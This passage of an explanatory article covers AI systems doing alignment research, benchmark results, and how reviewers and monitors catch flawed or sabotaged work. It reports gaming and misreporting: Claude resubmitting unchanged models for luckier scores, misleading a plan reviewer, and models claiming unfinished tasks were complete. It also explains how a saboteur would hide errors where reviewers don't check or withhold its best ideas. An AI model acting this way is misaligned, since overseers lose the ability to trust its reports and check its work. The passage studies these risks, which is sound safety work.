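Some tricks would have passed a common test for overfitting, which is to try a method on data unlike the data used to develop it. Methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also scored well on the different problems the researchers had set aside. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets.

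The researchers tried two methods that Claude had found on the chatbot task on mathematics and coding. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on coding. The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It produced a gain of half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's summary calls this Claude's most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The trial therefore doesn't show how the method that scored 0.97 would have done.

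The researchers could still understand Claude's methods, and understanding and verifying them took far less time than inventing them would have. This supports Leike's principle for problems that have a score. Wen and colleagues expect the methods to become harder to verify if developers reward only the score, because nothing would then encourage a system to find methods that people can follow.

### Ten alignment failures

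A later experiment used problems closer to those of ordinary chatbots. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five copies worked on each failure, and each attempt involved training a small model for about half an hour.

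Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the training had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these results. If a method closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another, the ordinary average is 50%, but the geometric mean is

$$\sqrt{0.9\times0.1}=30\%$$

If the method makes no progress on one of the benchmarks, the geometric mean is zero. Claude therefore had to improve all of them.

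The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing what the user wants) of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that Claude had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when Claude worked with only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so the people who chose a varied set of benchmarks probably contributed a good deal to the success.

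Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. They found that giving Claude a human idea to start from did not improve its results.

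A monitor looked for cheating in all 1,601 attempts, and the researchers excluded the 39 (2.4%) where it found some. In 26 of these, Claude resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, which it described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight, Claude tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. The true rate of cheating could be higher, since the monitor may have missed some.

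Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which is closer to the plan for successive generations of AI. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet was optimizing for the same kind of automated audit that produced these figures, and the audit covered only the ten failures. The result therefore doesn't show that training by Sonnet could replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment work.

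### What the scores leave out

People can use a benchmark score to check whether a method improved the measured behaviour, even if they don't understand how the method works. They still have to judge whether the benchmark measures the right thing and whether the training made the model worse in other ways. Chen and colleagues tested the models' mathematics, general knowledge and ability to follow instructions, but a method could have damaged an ability they didn't test. They also did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in earlier models for anyone to measure.

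Someone also has to judge how strong the combined evidence from many good results is. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all provide evidence against scheming but depend on the same assumption about how models work. To illustrate why this matters with invented numbers, suppose a new model has a 50% chance of being a schemer. A model that isn't scheming passes the test in every paper, while a schemer has a 50% chance of passing each one. If the tests are independent, a schemer passes all ten about 0.1% of the time, so a model that passes them all has about a 0.1% chance of being a schemer.

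Now add a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case a schemer passes every test. Let $s$ be the probability that a schemer passes all ten. The probability that a model which passed them all is a schemer is then $s/(1+s)$:

$$s=0.1+0.9\times0.5^{10}\approx0.101,\qquad \frac{s}{1+s}\approx9\%$$

The risk is more than 90 times what it seemed, even if every paper reports its own results correctly. A hundred more papers that make the same assumption would still leave the risk at about 9%.

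Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI systems, because copies of a model have the same training and can produce more papers than people can compare. They argue for this without measurements. The nine copies of Claude provide some evidence, since the copies soon settled on similar ideas when they weren't given different starting points.

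### Unfinished work that looks finished

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) reports that on work that is harder to score, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often skipped the difficult parts of large tasks, stopped early and claimed to have finished. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published study and test some further questions, it often left out substantial parts without saying so. When he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not.

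Using another copy of the model as a reviewer helped, but the first copy's description of its work sometimes persuaded the reviewer that it had succeeded. This occasionally happened even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer exactly which kind of cheating to look for. Runs that cheated and exaggerated achieved less but looked better, so a good review could be a poor sign of progress. Greenblatt thinks the main cause is training in which graders rewarded work that only looked good.

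This is one person's experience, mostly with one company's models on unusually hard tasks, and he did not measure how often each problem occurred. Tests by AI companies have found similar problems. Bowkis and colleagues cite results on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time.

Greenblatt was disputing a common view at AI companies. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" despite some issues. In the replies to Greenblatt's post, an AI company employee similarly argued that current models do not scheme or strategically cover up their mistakes. Greenblatt agreed with much of this. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic had announced improvements in many of these behaviours with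 Opus 4.7, and a third noted that employees in large organisations also exaggerate their work.

One reply raised the more worrying possibility that developers will train models that never exaggerate but still cannot reliably solve hard alignment problems. Such a model's honest mistakes could convince both people and the model itself, and would be harder to notice than the skipped work Greenblatt describes.

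In April, Greenblatt estimated a 70% chance that the problems he had seen would be much rarer within a year on comparable tasks. He thought they would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is not much easier than doing the work. Anthropic has since released several newer models, so his account of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may not apply to them.

Some work becomes easier to check with time. For example, people can assess a strategy memo six months later by seeing whether its predictions came true. Developers could use such delayed results to train AI systems to do better research. But they could not safely judge a safety argument this way if testing it required deploying the model.

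### Careless and deliberate errors

Deliberate deception would be harder to catch than careless errors. A careless error can be anywhere, including where reviewers check, but a system deliberately undermining a safety argument would put the error where reviewers seemed unlikely to look.

If a reviewer has time to check 60 of a research project's 100 steps and recognises any error in those 60, they will catch a randomly placed error 60% of the time. A system that can predict which steps the reviewer will check can put its error in one of the other 40, where the reviewer will never catch it. Choosing the 60 steps at random after the system has finished would restore the 60% detection rate, but only for errors the reviewer can recognise.

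In an example from Leike, someone who controls the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor, a hidden way to make the model misbehave. A reviewer who doesn't know this could read the training code and miss the flaw. Leike also points out that reviewers who suspect code is dangerous cannot simply run it to see what happens, so rewriting it could be easier than finding what is wrong with it.

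Carelessness also tends to leave more clues than sabotage does. If the project contained three randomly placed errors, the reviewer would find at least one about 94% of the time, and would then have a reason to look for more. A saboteur needs only one error and can do everything else well. It could also withhold its best ideas, as Carlsmith notes, which would leave no error to find. Reviewers who are good at catching accidental errors may therefore be poor at catching deliberate ones. Carlsmith bases his optimism about empirical research on scientists' record of evaluating one another's work, but he acknowledges that they have seldom faced much sabotage.

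Training on people's approval can have a similar effect even if the system doesn't intend to deceive, because it removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. This is one reason Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-written alignment research to be harder to find than errors in human research. They also expect AI systems to make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an AI system doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal a test's purpose to the model being tested.

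Reviewers can get further evidence from how a system produced its work. Carlsmith compares this to judging an alibi. A detailed, consistent story is good evidence if the suspect could not have made it up, but much weaker if the suspect is an extremely skilled liar. The monitor in the experiment by Chen and colleagues could read Claude's written reasoning as well as its results. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Opus 4.8's attempts to misbehave still tend to appear in that reasoning, though this might not be true of future models. For Opus 4.8, the company is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating.
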